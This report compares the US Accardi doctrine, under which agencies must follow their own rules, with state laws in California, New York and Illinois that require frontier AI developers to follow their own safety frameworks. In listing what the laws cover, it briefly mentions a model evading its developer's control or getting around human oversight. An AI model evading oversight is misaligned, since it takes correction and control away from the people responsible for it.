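# The Accardi Doctrine: Government Agencies Bound by Their Own Rules, and Its Lessons for AI Developers Bound by Their Own Safety Frameworks

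## Agency rules and AI safety frameworks: the background

The Accardi doctrine is a principle of United States administrative law, the law that governs what government agencies may do and how they must do it. It requires an agency to follow its own valid rules while they remain in force, even rules it was free not to make. The doctrine is named after *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a deportation case that the Supreme Court decided in 1954. Courts have since held agencies to their own rules in many other kinds of dispute, including those over the firing of government employees and the recognition of American Indian tribes (Magill, 2009, *Agency Self-Regulation*).

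The Accardi doctrine applies only to government, but it is relevant to artificial intelligence because several states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers through documents that the developers write themselves. California's law, passed in 2025, requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. This puts them in roughly the same position as agencies, which have long had a legal duty to follow their own rules. However, companies, regulators and judges can apply lessons from the agency cases to AI developers only by analogy.

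### Agencies and their discretion

An agency is a government body, such as a department or commission, that acts under powers given by statute. Agencies make rules for the public, take violators to court and decide who gets a benefit or a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). The Supreme Court has said that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some.

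An agency's discretion is the room for choice that a statute leaves it, and statutes differ a great deal in how much they leave. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013) gives examples of both extremes. Congress set the minimum premiums for federal pension insurance to the dollar, so the agency that runs the scheme cannot change them. The Agricultural Adjustment Act, by contrast, requires little more than that the marketing of crops be "orderly", and the Secretary of Agriculture must decide which crops need marketing orders and how to divide the market among growers.

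An agency can use that discretion one case at a time. Magill gives the example of a statute that, like the Federal Trade Commission Act, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and leaves it to an agency to prevent them. The Commission could sue one company after another and let the results gradually define "deceptive". Or it could limit its own options by announcing in advance which practices it regards as deceptive, or by promising every accused company a hearing.

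Magill calls this self-regulation and defines it narrowly, as a limit that an agency places on its own discretion when no statute, court order or presidential command requires it to act. Such limits are very common. The Social Security Administration replaced much of the open question of whether an applicant is disabled with a grid of more objective questions. The Justice Department's manual for federal prosecutors rules out a second prosecution over substantially the same events after a state has brought one, although the Supreme Court reads the Constitution to allow both. Some limits concern only procedure, such as the Food and Drug Administration's decision to invite public comment on documents that it could have issued without any.

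Magill finds several sensible reasons for an agency to limit its own options voluntarily. Its leaders want to control what hundreds of officials do in the field. They may want outsiders to rely on the agency's position and plan around it, or they may want a policy to survive the next administration. Not every agency sees the same advantage. When Magill wrote, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had both published guidelines on how they judge mergers, but the Federal Communications Commission, which also reviews some mergers, had not.

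In this report, a self-authored rule is one whose author must also obey it, whether or not somebody else ordered the author to write it. This category is broader than Magill's, which leaves out rules that a statute requires an agency to adopt because voluntary limits are better evidence of what agencies want. Those required rules are important to a comparison with AI developers because a large developer in California must now have a safety framework but still chooses most of what goes into it. The nearest parallel is an agency that must make a rule by statute but can decide its substance.

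### Legislative rules, guidance and the procedure for making them

Agencies put their rules into documents that differ widely in legal weight. Legislative rules carry the most. Despite the name, agencies write them, using power that the legislature has delegated. These rules have the force of law, and a company that breaks one can face penalties.

Guidance lacks the force of law. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) divides it into interpretive rules, which explain how an agency reads a statute or regulation, and general statements of policy, which explain how it plans to use its discretion. Agencies issue guidance as manuals, memos, compliance guides and training materials.

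Before issuing a legislative rule, an agency must usually use notice-and-comment rulemaking. It first publishes notice of the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and invites public comment. It must then address the comments. In 2024 the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one comment adequately. Finally, the agency publishes the finished rule, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect.

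Guidance is exempt from notice and comment, and so are rules on an agency's management or personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The exemption for management and personnel rules probably covers a fair number of the rules that agencies write for themselves.

The procedure can be slow. An advisory committee reported in 2000 that the federal workplace-safety agency took ten years on average to produce a health or safety standard, though missing data and lawsuits may have caused as much of the delay as the procedure did. An agency must also generally repeat the procedure it used to issue a rule if it wants to amend or repeal that rule, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), which cites the Supreme Court. Agencies can issue and withdraw guidance much more quickly.

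The two kinds of document are hard to tell apart, and the distinction can have large consequences. *Internal Administrative Law* (Metzger and Stack, 2017) opens with the Obama administration's immigration memos, in which the Secretary of Homeland Security told the department's own officials whom to treat as a priority for deportation and who could apply for relief. Although the memos were formally instructions to staff, about five million people stood to qualify for relief, and two federal courts held that the department had violated the procedural requirements for agency action. The Supreme Court split evenly in 2016, which left that result in place.

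Metzger and Stack think that internal instructions of this kind should count as law, since officials treat them as binding. They also argue that courts have damaged this internal law by enforcing it. If firm written instructions to staff expose an agency to lawsuits, the agency has a reason to write fewer of them, or vaguer ones. Any statute that penalises an AI developer for breaking its own framework raises the same worry, because the easiest way for the developer to avoid a breach is to promise little.

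### What a court can do

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute behind the notice-and-comment procedure, also lets people whom an agency has harmed sue it in federal court, a process called judicial review. The key provision, section 706 (U.S. Code, *Scope of review*, 2011), directs courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that is "not in accordance with law" or that the agency took without following a legally required procedure.

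A court that sets aside a decision cancels it, and the agency must usually decide again. Suppose a department refuses someone a licence without holding the hearing that a statute guarantees. The court can cancel the refusal, but the department must then hold the hearing and may refuse the licence again. The APA also does not provide for money damages.

Section 706 does not mention an agency's own rules. Under the Accardi doctrine, however, a court will ordinarily treat the missing hearing as a ground for cancelling the refusal even if only the department's own regulations guarantee that hearing.

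Courts also review an agency's reasoning by asking whether its decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must have looked at the relevant data and given a satisfactory explanation, but a judge may not overturn the decision simply because they prefer a different policy. This test is separate from whether the agency followed its own rules, since a carefully reasoned decision can still break one.

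To bring such a case, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury to the plaintiff that the agency caused and that a ruling would probably cure. An interest in good government that every citizen shares is not enough. The plaintiff must also challenge a final action, so courts mostly cannot review drafts and preliminary steps. Courts also decline to review decisions for which a statute supplies no standard, because there is "no law to apply". An agency's decision not to prosecute someone is normally one of these.

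An agency can open its decisions to court review by writing rules for how it will make them. Magill describes a group that sought recognition as an Indian tribe and sued when the Department of the Interior refused. Judge Richard Posner wrote that courts would ordinarily not decide such a question. But the department had issued regulations listing the criteria for recognition, so the court had a standard for judging the refusal.

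### Frontier AI frameworks

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published set of protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks from its most capable models. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as giving a person with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for it and add safeguards if a model comes close. Frameworks began as voluntary company policies. METR, a research organisation that helped to originate the idea, dates the first to September 2023 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

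State legislatures have since made the practice mandatory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It therefore requires every large frontier developer to have a framework and comply with it. A developer falls into this category if it trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, takes in over $500 million a year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the approach "very light-touch" compared with an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that companies design their own risk practices under this approach because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims.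 New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

### Rules that their author can rewrite

Government agencies and AI developers both write rules that they themselves must follow. The Department of the Interior wrote the criteria it had to apply when recognising tribes, and Anthropic, an AI developer, writes the policy it must follow. Each could have written a weaker rule at the start, and each can replace the present one if it becomes inconvenient, which raises the question of in what sense such a rule binds anybody.

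Agencies are bound by their own rules partly because courts enforce them. An agency cannot excuse itself from a rule that a court will enforce, at least while the rule exists. It can change the rule, but Magill points out that doing so is burdensome. The agency must spend time and staff on the new rule, then be ready to defend it in court as reasonable, including its reasons for abandoning the old one. The agency's obligation is therefore to follow the rule or change it properly.

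Developers revise their frameworks far more easily than agencies revise their rules. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onward. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came near the framework's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. In the version that METR analysed in 2025, a model that reached that threshold needed safeguards during development as well as before release.

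Revising a framework doesn't prove bad faith. Models change quickly, a framework from 2023 would miss dangers that matter now, and a revision can tighten a rule as well as loosen it. But a developer can amend its framework without a public comment period. California requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If the strength of a rule that an organization writes for itself depends on how hard the rule is to change, these frameworks are weaker than an agency's legislative rules.

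The main difference between the two settings is who gets hurt. An agency uses public power over individuals when it deports them, fires them or denies their claims. The person affected usually knows about the decision, and a court can cancel it. A developer is a private firm without such power. It needs no grant from Congress to train a model and may generally do whatever the law does not forbid.

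An AI developer's safety framework mostly protects people who have no dealings with the developer. California's law covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage, and the victims might never have used the model or heard of the company. Hardly anyone could point to an injury of their own before such an event, and cancelling the company's decision afterwards would help nobody. Fairness to the person whose case an official is deciding is a natural reason to hold an agency to its rules, but it therefore gives little support for holding an AI developer to its framework. The developer's duty has to rest mainly on the size of the harm and on how little outsiders can see of the company's work.

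## The Accardi case and the decisions that built on it

The Supreme Court had held agencies to their own rules more than twenty years before it heard Joseph Accardi's case. In the two main earlier cases, however, the people complaining had a claim apart from the broken rule. Railways wanted to keep money they had charged at an officially approved rate, and an immigrant had a right to stay unless the government proved a ground for deportation set by Congress. Accardi was only asking for a favour, but the Court decided by five votes to four that the Attorney General had to follow his own procedure even in refusing one.

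### Sugar rates and an unsworn witness

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona Grocery Co. v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway Co.* (1932) concerned the price of shipping sugar from California to Phoenix. In 1921 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, set a maximum rate of 96.5 cents per hundred pounds. The railways charged 96 cents and later voluntarily cut the rate twice, to 86.5 and then 84 cents. The Commission then reviewed the rates on what it considered a more comprehensive record and decided that anything above 71 or 73 cents, depending on where the shipment began, had been unreasonable since July 1922. It ordered the railways to refund the difference to their customers.

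The railways refused, and the Court took their side. It reasoned that the Commission acted as a legislature when it set a rate for the future, and its order had the force of a statute. When it ordered compensation for past overcharging, it acted as a court and had to apply the rate that was law at the time. The Commission could replace that rate for the future "as often as occasion might require", but it could not make companies pay compensation for having obeyed it.

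The ruling left customers, who had a statutory right to reasonable rates, without compensation for whatever they overpaid while a mistaken maximum stood. Justices Holmes and Brandeis dissented. The majority reasoned that Congress had chosen this system when it gave the Commission power to legislate. A rule therefore bound the Commission while it stood, even after the Commission had come to think it wrong.

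The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) is closer to Accardi's situation. Harry Bridges, who had come from Australia in 1920, led the longshoremen's union on the Pacific coast. The government wanted to deport him over his alleged ties to the Communist Party. Its first attempt failed in January 1940. Congress then amended the statute to cover past as well as present membership, and the government tried again.

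Under the immigration service's rules, an investigator who wanted to use a witness's statement as evidence had to take it under oath and ask the witness to sign it. A man named O'Neil had supposedly told investigators that he once saw Bridges pasting assessment stamps into a Communist Party book. At the hearing, O'Neil denied having said so. The earlier statement was unsworn and unsigned, and nothing showed that anyone had asked him to swear to it or sign it, but the hearing officer accepted it as evidence.

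The Attorney General admitted the breach but argued that Bridges had waived the point by objecting to the statement at the hearing without mentioning the rules. The Court held that Bridges had raised the rules in time, because he had cited them before the Board of Immigration Appeals and the Attorney General, who made the decision. He could insist on the rules because they were there to protect him, as "safeguards against essentially unfair procedures".

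The Court also found that the breach could have affected the outcome. The Attorney General had relied on O'Neil's statement and the testimony of one other witness, who was hostile to Bridges. It was unclear whether the Attorney General would have found Bridges to be a party member on that witness's testimony alone. As a separate ground for its decision, the Court held that the Attorney General had read "affiliation" with the party far too loosely.

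### The list of one hundred

In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Accardi, a native of Italy who had entered the United States by train from Canada in 1932 without a visa or an inspection. He never disputed that this made him deportable. In 1948, a year after the government began proceedings, he applied for suspension of deportation. The Immigration Act of 1917 provided that the Attorney General "may" let a deportable person stay who had shown good moral character for five years and who either had lived in the country for seven years or had a spouse, parent or child, lawfully in the country, whom the deportation would seriously harm financially.

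The Attorney General had delegated this choice by regulation. A hearing officer considered the application first, then the Commissioner of Immigration, then the Board of Immigration Appeals. The Attorney General appointed the Board's members and could dismiss them at any time. But the regulations required the Board to exercise the same discretion that the statute gave him. They also made its decision final unless he reviewed the case himself, and he could review any case he chose.

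Accardi lost at all three levels, the last in April 1953, and a first court challenge failed. On May 15, four days before he was due to leave the country, his wife filed a second challenge, which newly alleged that the Attorney General had prejudged his case. In October 1952, before the Board had ruled, the Attorney General had announced at a press conference that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". According to the petition, he had also drawn up a confidential list of one hundred of them, including Accardi, and the Justice Department had circulated it to the immigration service and the Board. The government's lawyer called the claim of prejudgment "frivolous" but also told the court that Accardi was on the Attorney General's "proscribed list of alien deportees".

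The trial judge refused to hear evidence about the list. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld that refusal in *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1953), with one judge dissenting. The majority thought the official record amply supported the decision to deport Accardi, and that mere suspicion of outside influence did not entitle him to a hearing.

Justice Clark, writing for the Supreme Court, cited *Bridges* to show that the regulations had the force of law, so Accardi could claim the rights they gave him just as he could claim rights under the statute. The regulations gave the Board "discretion", which Clark took to mean that its members must decide according to their own understanding and conscience. The regulations also provided for review by the Attorney General, which would make little sense if the Board's decisions were already his own. As long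 as the regulations remained in force, therefore, the Attorney General "denies himself the right to sidestep the Board" or to dictate its decisions.

The remaining question was whether circulating a list counted as dictating the Board's decision. The petition did not allege that the Attorney General had ordered anyone to refuse Accardi, and Clark thought it would be naive to expect anything so heavy-handed. The Board's members worked for the Attorney General, and he had announced his views on their pending cases. Accardi had also offered to prove that the Commissioner of Immigration told his former lawyer, "We can't do a thing in your case", because of the list. Clark held that this was enough to entitle Accardi to a hearing.

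The Court granted Accardi only a hearing and did not consider whether he deserved to stay. At the hearing, in the trial court, he could try to prove that the Board had not decided for itself. If he succeeded, the Board would have to reconsider his application without regard to the list, but it could refuse him again.

The ruling took little power away from the Attorney General. He could have called up Accardi's case and refused the application in his own name, or he could have amended the regulations. But he could not make the decision himself and let it pass as the Board's. This still constrained him, because an official who has to decide openly also has to take the blame for the decision.

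### Jackson's dissent

Justice Jackson, dissenting with three others, thought the decision proved that hard cases make bad law. He wrote that suspending a lawful deportation was an act of grace, much like a pardon. In his view, the statute allowed the Attorney General to help a person who met its conditions but gave that person no right to stay. Accardi had sued by habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful custody, and Jackson thought habeas corpus existed to enforce legal rights and that Accardi had none. *Bridges* was different because Bridges was contesting the deportation order itself.

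This is a convincing account of the statute, but the majority did not contradict it. The majority found Accardi's right in the regulations, which promised a decision by the Board. People often have a right to a procedure without having a right to the result they hope for. For example, someone who enters a competition is not entitled to the prize, but can fairly complain if the rules promise a jury and the sponsor picks the winner.

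Jackson also thought it absurd to treat the Board as independent, since the Attorney General had created it and chosen its members, who answered only to him. In Jackson's view, the Board's refusal was legally the Attorney General's own, and nobody could challenge it by showing that he "overinfluenced members of his own staff". But this argument conflicts with the regulations, in which the Attorney General gave the Board discretion as wide as his own, though he could have made it a panel of advisers.

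Jackson's argument about delegation is harder to answer. Congress had given the power to suspend deportations to the Attorney General alone, and had kept the right to overrule him. Jackson did not believe Congress would have let the Attorney General delegate that power to a board whose members the Senate never confirmed. If he was right, the regulations could not validly make the Board's judgment independent of the Attorney General's, and the government can hardly be bound by a rule it had no power to make. Clark called the regulations valid in his opinion but did not address this argument. The Court faced a version of it three years later.

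### Accardi loses

Accardi got his hearing, and the evidence went against him. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), James McGranery, who had been Attorney General in October 1952, testified that there was no list and that he had never discussed the matter with any member of the Board. Accardi was in a "deportation program", but only one of the Board's five members had definitely known this when they decided the case. Another said that he might have known, and the other three, including the chairman, had learned of it afterwards. The trial judge found that the members had decided "free from any dictation or suggestion".

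On appeal, the three judges of the Second Circuit each read the 1954 opinion differently. Judge Frank thought the Attorney General's statements had unconsciously influenced the Board, so that it had never really used its discretion. The chief judge thought Accardi had only to prove that the list existed, that he was on it and that the Board knew. Judge Harlan, in dissent, thought the question was whether the Board had made up its own mind, and that the trial judge had already found that it had. The Supreme Court agreed with Harlan and would not overturn that finding on the basis of "speculation on the effect of subconscious psychological pressures".

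Justice Black, joined by Justice Frankfurter, objected that this was the wrong question. He thought the regulations entitled Accardi to a fair hearing before the Attorney General made up his mind, and that McGranery had plainly done so already. McGranery testified that he moved to deport Accardi because his own investigation had satisfied him that Accardi was a racketeer. On the day the Board turned Accardi down, a press release from the next Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, also called him a racketeer. The Board had no evidence of that, and it found that day that people considered Accardi a person of good moral character. Black thought the department might have confused him with somebody else.

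Black also objected that the trial had relied mostly on asking the Board's members whether anyone had influenced them, a kind of questioning that courts do not allow for judges. The Attorney General could dismiss these members at will, and their department was giving his program great prominence. Black also pointed out that nobody singled out by the program had yet won a final decision to stay. In the one case where the Board had recommended letting someone stay, the department announced that it would discipline the hearing officer for failing to bring out damaging information, and the Board agreed to hear the case again.

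The record of results is suggestive but weak. The government could cite only four cases in its defence, and a department that picked its targets carefully would win most of its cases anyway. Black's first argument also has broad implications. The regulations let the Attorney General review the Board's decisions and did not forbid him to hold an opinion in the meantime, so on Black's reading it is unclear how he could run a deportation campaign at all. Black's complaint about the evidence is stronger, because the majority's test depends on what the members were thinking, and the only witnesses to that were the members themselves, who worked for the man accused of pressuring them.

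The two decisions together show how limited the doctrine's protection is. Accardi had a right to a process, the courts found that he had received it, and he remained deportable. Anyone who claims that a formally independent decision-maker was actually controlled by someone else will have the same difficulty proving it.

An AI developer could easily create the same difficulty. Suppose its safety framework gives an internal board the final say on whether to release a model, and the chief executive announces a release date before the board has met. If a regulator followed the Court's 1954 reasoning, the chief executive would have broken the framework if the announcement dictated the board's decision. If the regulator also followed the 1955 reasoning, the announcement would not be enough to prove this as long as the board's members said they had decided freely. The analogy suggests that a duty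 to run a named test, or to read a particular report before approving a release, will be easier to enforce than a duty to exercise independent judgment.

### "Absolute discretion"

John Service had the kind of evidence that Accardi lacked. Service, an American diplomat who had spent ten years in China, gave copies of some of his reports to the editor of a magazine called *Amerasia* in 1945. A grand jury refused to indict him. The State Department investigated his loyalty repeatedly over the next six years and cleared him each time. In December 1951 a separate body, the Civil Service Commission's Loyalty Review Board, reviewed the same evidence, reported a reasonable doubt about his loyalty and advised the department to remove him. Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed him the same day.

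The McCarran Rider, a clause in the State Department's annual funding law, let Secretary Acheson dismiss any employee "in his absolute discretion" whenever he thought it advisable in the interests of the United States. But the department had adopted regulations for loyalty cases. Under the 1949 version, a case closed once the Deputy Under Secretary cleared the employee, and the Secretary could step in only if an employee who had lost appealed to him. The 1951 version required the decision to be based on the complete file, including the testimony.

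In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court did not need to choose between the two versions of the rules, because Acheson had broken both. The Deputy Under Secretary had cleared Service in 1951, which should have ended the matter under the older rules. Acheson also broke the newer rules, because he stated in an affidavit that he had not read the testimony given to the Loyalty Review Board and had made no independent judgment on the record.

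The lower courts had upheld the dismissal on the theory that Acheson could not limit his own discretion. They reasoned that Congress had granted a power of summary dismissal because it thought the ordinary loyalty procedures inadequate, so the Secretary had no authority to reimpose them on himself. Jackson made a similar argument about delegation, also objecting that an official had no authority to give up a free choice Congress had given him.

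Harlan, who had joined the Supreme Court in the meantime, wrote the opinion rejecting this. The department had told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that it treated the McCarran Rider as subject to procedural limits, and Congress had kept re-enacting the rider unchanged. Harlan also saw no conflict between a broad grant of power and a rule that narrows its use, since the statute in Accardi's case had been just as broad. Acheson did not have to adopt stricter substantive or procedural standards, but once he had, he could not ignore them "so long as the Regulations remained unchanged". The opinion called this the "Accardi doctrine", and no justice dissented.

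*Service* is the clearest example of a rule binding an official who was not required to make it. The Court's answer to the delegation argument is limited, though, because it relies partly on Congress having known about the self-imposed limits and left them alone, which will not be true of every agency rule. The government also did not dispute that *Accardi* would control if the regulations applied and Acheson had violated them, so the Court did not have to justify the doctrine itself. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the Court applied the same principle to the Interior Department's dismissal of an employee.

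### A committee of Congress

In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the Accardi principle beyond the executive branch to a congressional committee. The House Committee on Un-American Activities had summoned Edward Yellin, a steelworker in Gary, Indiana, to a public hearing about Communists in the steel industry. His lawyer asked by telegram for a closed session. The committee's staff director refused by telegram, though he had no authority to do so. At the hearing, the chairman cut the lawyer off when he tried to put the telegrams on the record. Yellin refused to answer questions, and a court sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt of Congress.

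The committee's own Rule IV required a closed session if a majority of its members believed that public questioning might "unjustly injure" a witness's reputation. At the trial, Yellin's lawyer questioned the chairman about how the committee applied the rule. The chairman said that it held closed sessions to protect other people whom a witness might name, or to protect national defence, and that he knew of no other reason, which meant that the committee had left out the witness's own reputation.

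The government argued that Rule IV was meant to guide the committee and gave witnesses no rights. Chief Justice Warren, writing for five justices, pointed to the committee's other rules, which let witnesses bring a lawyer, avoid television cameras and answer accusations that others had made against them. The committee also had to give every witness a copy of the rules. Warren concluded that such rules existed for the witness's benefit, so the witness should be able to enforce them. He compared Yellin's case directly with Accardi's. The committee might still have decided to question Yellin in public, but he was entitled to have it consider his reputation first.

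Yellin's remedy had to differ from Accardi's, because there was no decision for anyone to make again. Yellin could not realistically have obtained a court order against the committee beforehand, and he could not sue it for damages afterwards. Answering in public and complaining later would have caused the harm he wanted to avoid. Warren decided that refusing to testify was Yellin's only protection, and reversed the conviction.

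Justice White, writing for the four dissenters, replied that Yellin had never told the committee that this was why he was refusing. He had relied on the First Amendment, and nothing suggested that he would have talked behind closed doors. If he had mentioned Rule IV, the committee could have corrected its mistake immediately. Warren answered that Yellin had no way of knowing about the breach until the chairman testified. Warren seems right about how the committee made its decision, but White was probably also right that the breach made no difference to what Yellin did. Clark and Harlan, who had written *Accardi* and *Service*, both joined the dissent, which did not reject the principle. White accepted that courts may apply a congressional rule that affects outsiders, though he thought they should do so sparingly, and he did not believe the committee had broken this one.

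*Yellin* matters for any comparison with AI developers because it indicates that the duty to follow one's own rules can exist without an agency or regulations made under a statute. The rules in that case belonged to a congressional committee. But the committee was still part of the government, which was trying to put a man in prison, so the case does not bring the doctrine any closer to covering private companies. Its immediate effect was on other witnesses. In *United States v. Grumman* (1964), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found two more of them not guilty, partly because of *Yellin*.

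The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the dispute over the Watergate tapes, but in *United States v. Caceres* (1979) it declined to throw out evidence that tax investigators had gathered in breach of their own rules. By the time the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp* (1998), judges were routinely calling the doctrine "well settled" or "familiar". But Merrill (2006), in *The Accardi Principle*, found that the Supreme Court had hinted at three different theories of where an agency's duty to follow its own rules comes from, and had left many questions about the duty's scope unanswered.

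## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

Three states have passed laws that require large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. California passed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, and its governor approved it on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models*. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year, then in March 2026 replaced the text with one that largely follows California's. Illinois's governor signed a third law, SB 315, in July 2026.

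### The compliance duty

The core of the California law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. New York and Illinois use the same verbs. "Implement" and "comply with" overlap, but a developer could do one without the other. A developer that announces a review board and never appoints anyone to it has failed to implement its framework. If it appoints the board but then releases a model without the promised review, it has failed to comply.

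In California, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework
2. setting and assessing thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
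5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, against theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that these processes happen
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

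All three laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The harm must be large enough and must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A framework therefore does not have to cover, for instance, discrimination or the effect of chatbots on teenagers, and a developer's promises on those subjects probably fall outside the compliance duty.

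### How much a framework has to contain

California requires a developer to describe its approach to catastrophic risks but lets the developer choose that approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. It said developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could lawfully state that it never hires outside evaluators. It could also set its danger threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it, and still fully comply with its framework.

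Legislators had a reason for leaving so much open. *Trust but Verify*, from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which acting early could lock in ineffective rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is supposed to produce evidence about risks and safeguards that later laws can use. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it depends on frameworks being specific enough to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment lists the level of detail among the choices California has to make in implementing the law.

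New York's wording is stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects. "Handles" suggests a working practice, whereas "approaches" could mean little more than an outlook, although a court might treat the two words as synonyms. "In detail" probably matters more. All three states penalise a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so in New York a framework full of vague assurances could itself be a violation, even if the developer kept to it. This partly answers the worry that a compliance duty rewards companies for promising little, though a detailed description of weak safeguards would still satisfy the law.

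Illinois kept the word "approaches", even though it passed its law after New York's amendment. A developer that operates in all three states will probably write one framework that meets the New York wording.

The laws are firmer about disclosure, because the legislatures set duties that a developer cannot loosen by rewriting its framework. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to fulfil its framework. It must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It must not make materially false or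 misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Who can enforce the duty

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compliance duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Who can sue for a breach of the framework | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
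| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Private right of action | None stated, but no express bar | Express bar | Express bar |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 1, 2028 |

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes any large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. New York and Illinois list the same failure among their violations. The amounts in the table are maximums, and all three laws tie the actual penalty to the severity of the violation. An earlier version of the California bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly committee.

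None of the penalty sections specifies how to count violations. If a developer skips the same promised test on four models, the maximum penalty in California could be $1 million or $4 million.

The New York and Illinois laws expressly bar individuals from suing under them when a developer breaks its framework. California's law has no such express bar, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor points out. Private plaintiffs probably gain little from this, because only the Attorney General can recover the penalty and the Legislature provided no other remedy for a broken framework. California does let employees who work on critical safety risks sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting certain dangers or violations.

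The New York and Illinois laws also leave remedies under other laws intact. A person injured by a model could presumably still sue the developer for negligence, and might cite the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness. But that claim would depend on the injury, so it would not help someone who wants the developer to follow its framework before anyone gets hurt.

### New York's office

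New York's law also provides for an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry it out. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying a share of its costs. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, so filing it is closer to registering a business than to obtaining a safety licence. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or to correct false information in it. The law does not allow the office to fine a company for breaking its own safety framework.

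The office's power to make rules could prove more important. The office may adopt regulations to implement the law, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. It could probably also define what describing something "in detail" involves. A rule that required a particular safeguard or set a danger threshold would be harder to defend, since the statute leaves both to the developer.

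California's legislators were more cautious about giving officials such power. They removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General use regulations to change which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature each year.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), goes further than the California and New York laws in checking whether developers keep their promises. It requires independent audits, which the other two do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's legislators had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the idea to address opposition to the bill.

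The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section on frameworks. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must compare what the company did with the commitments in its framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents.

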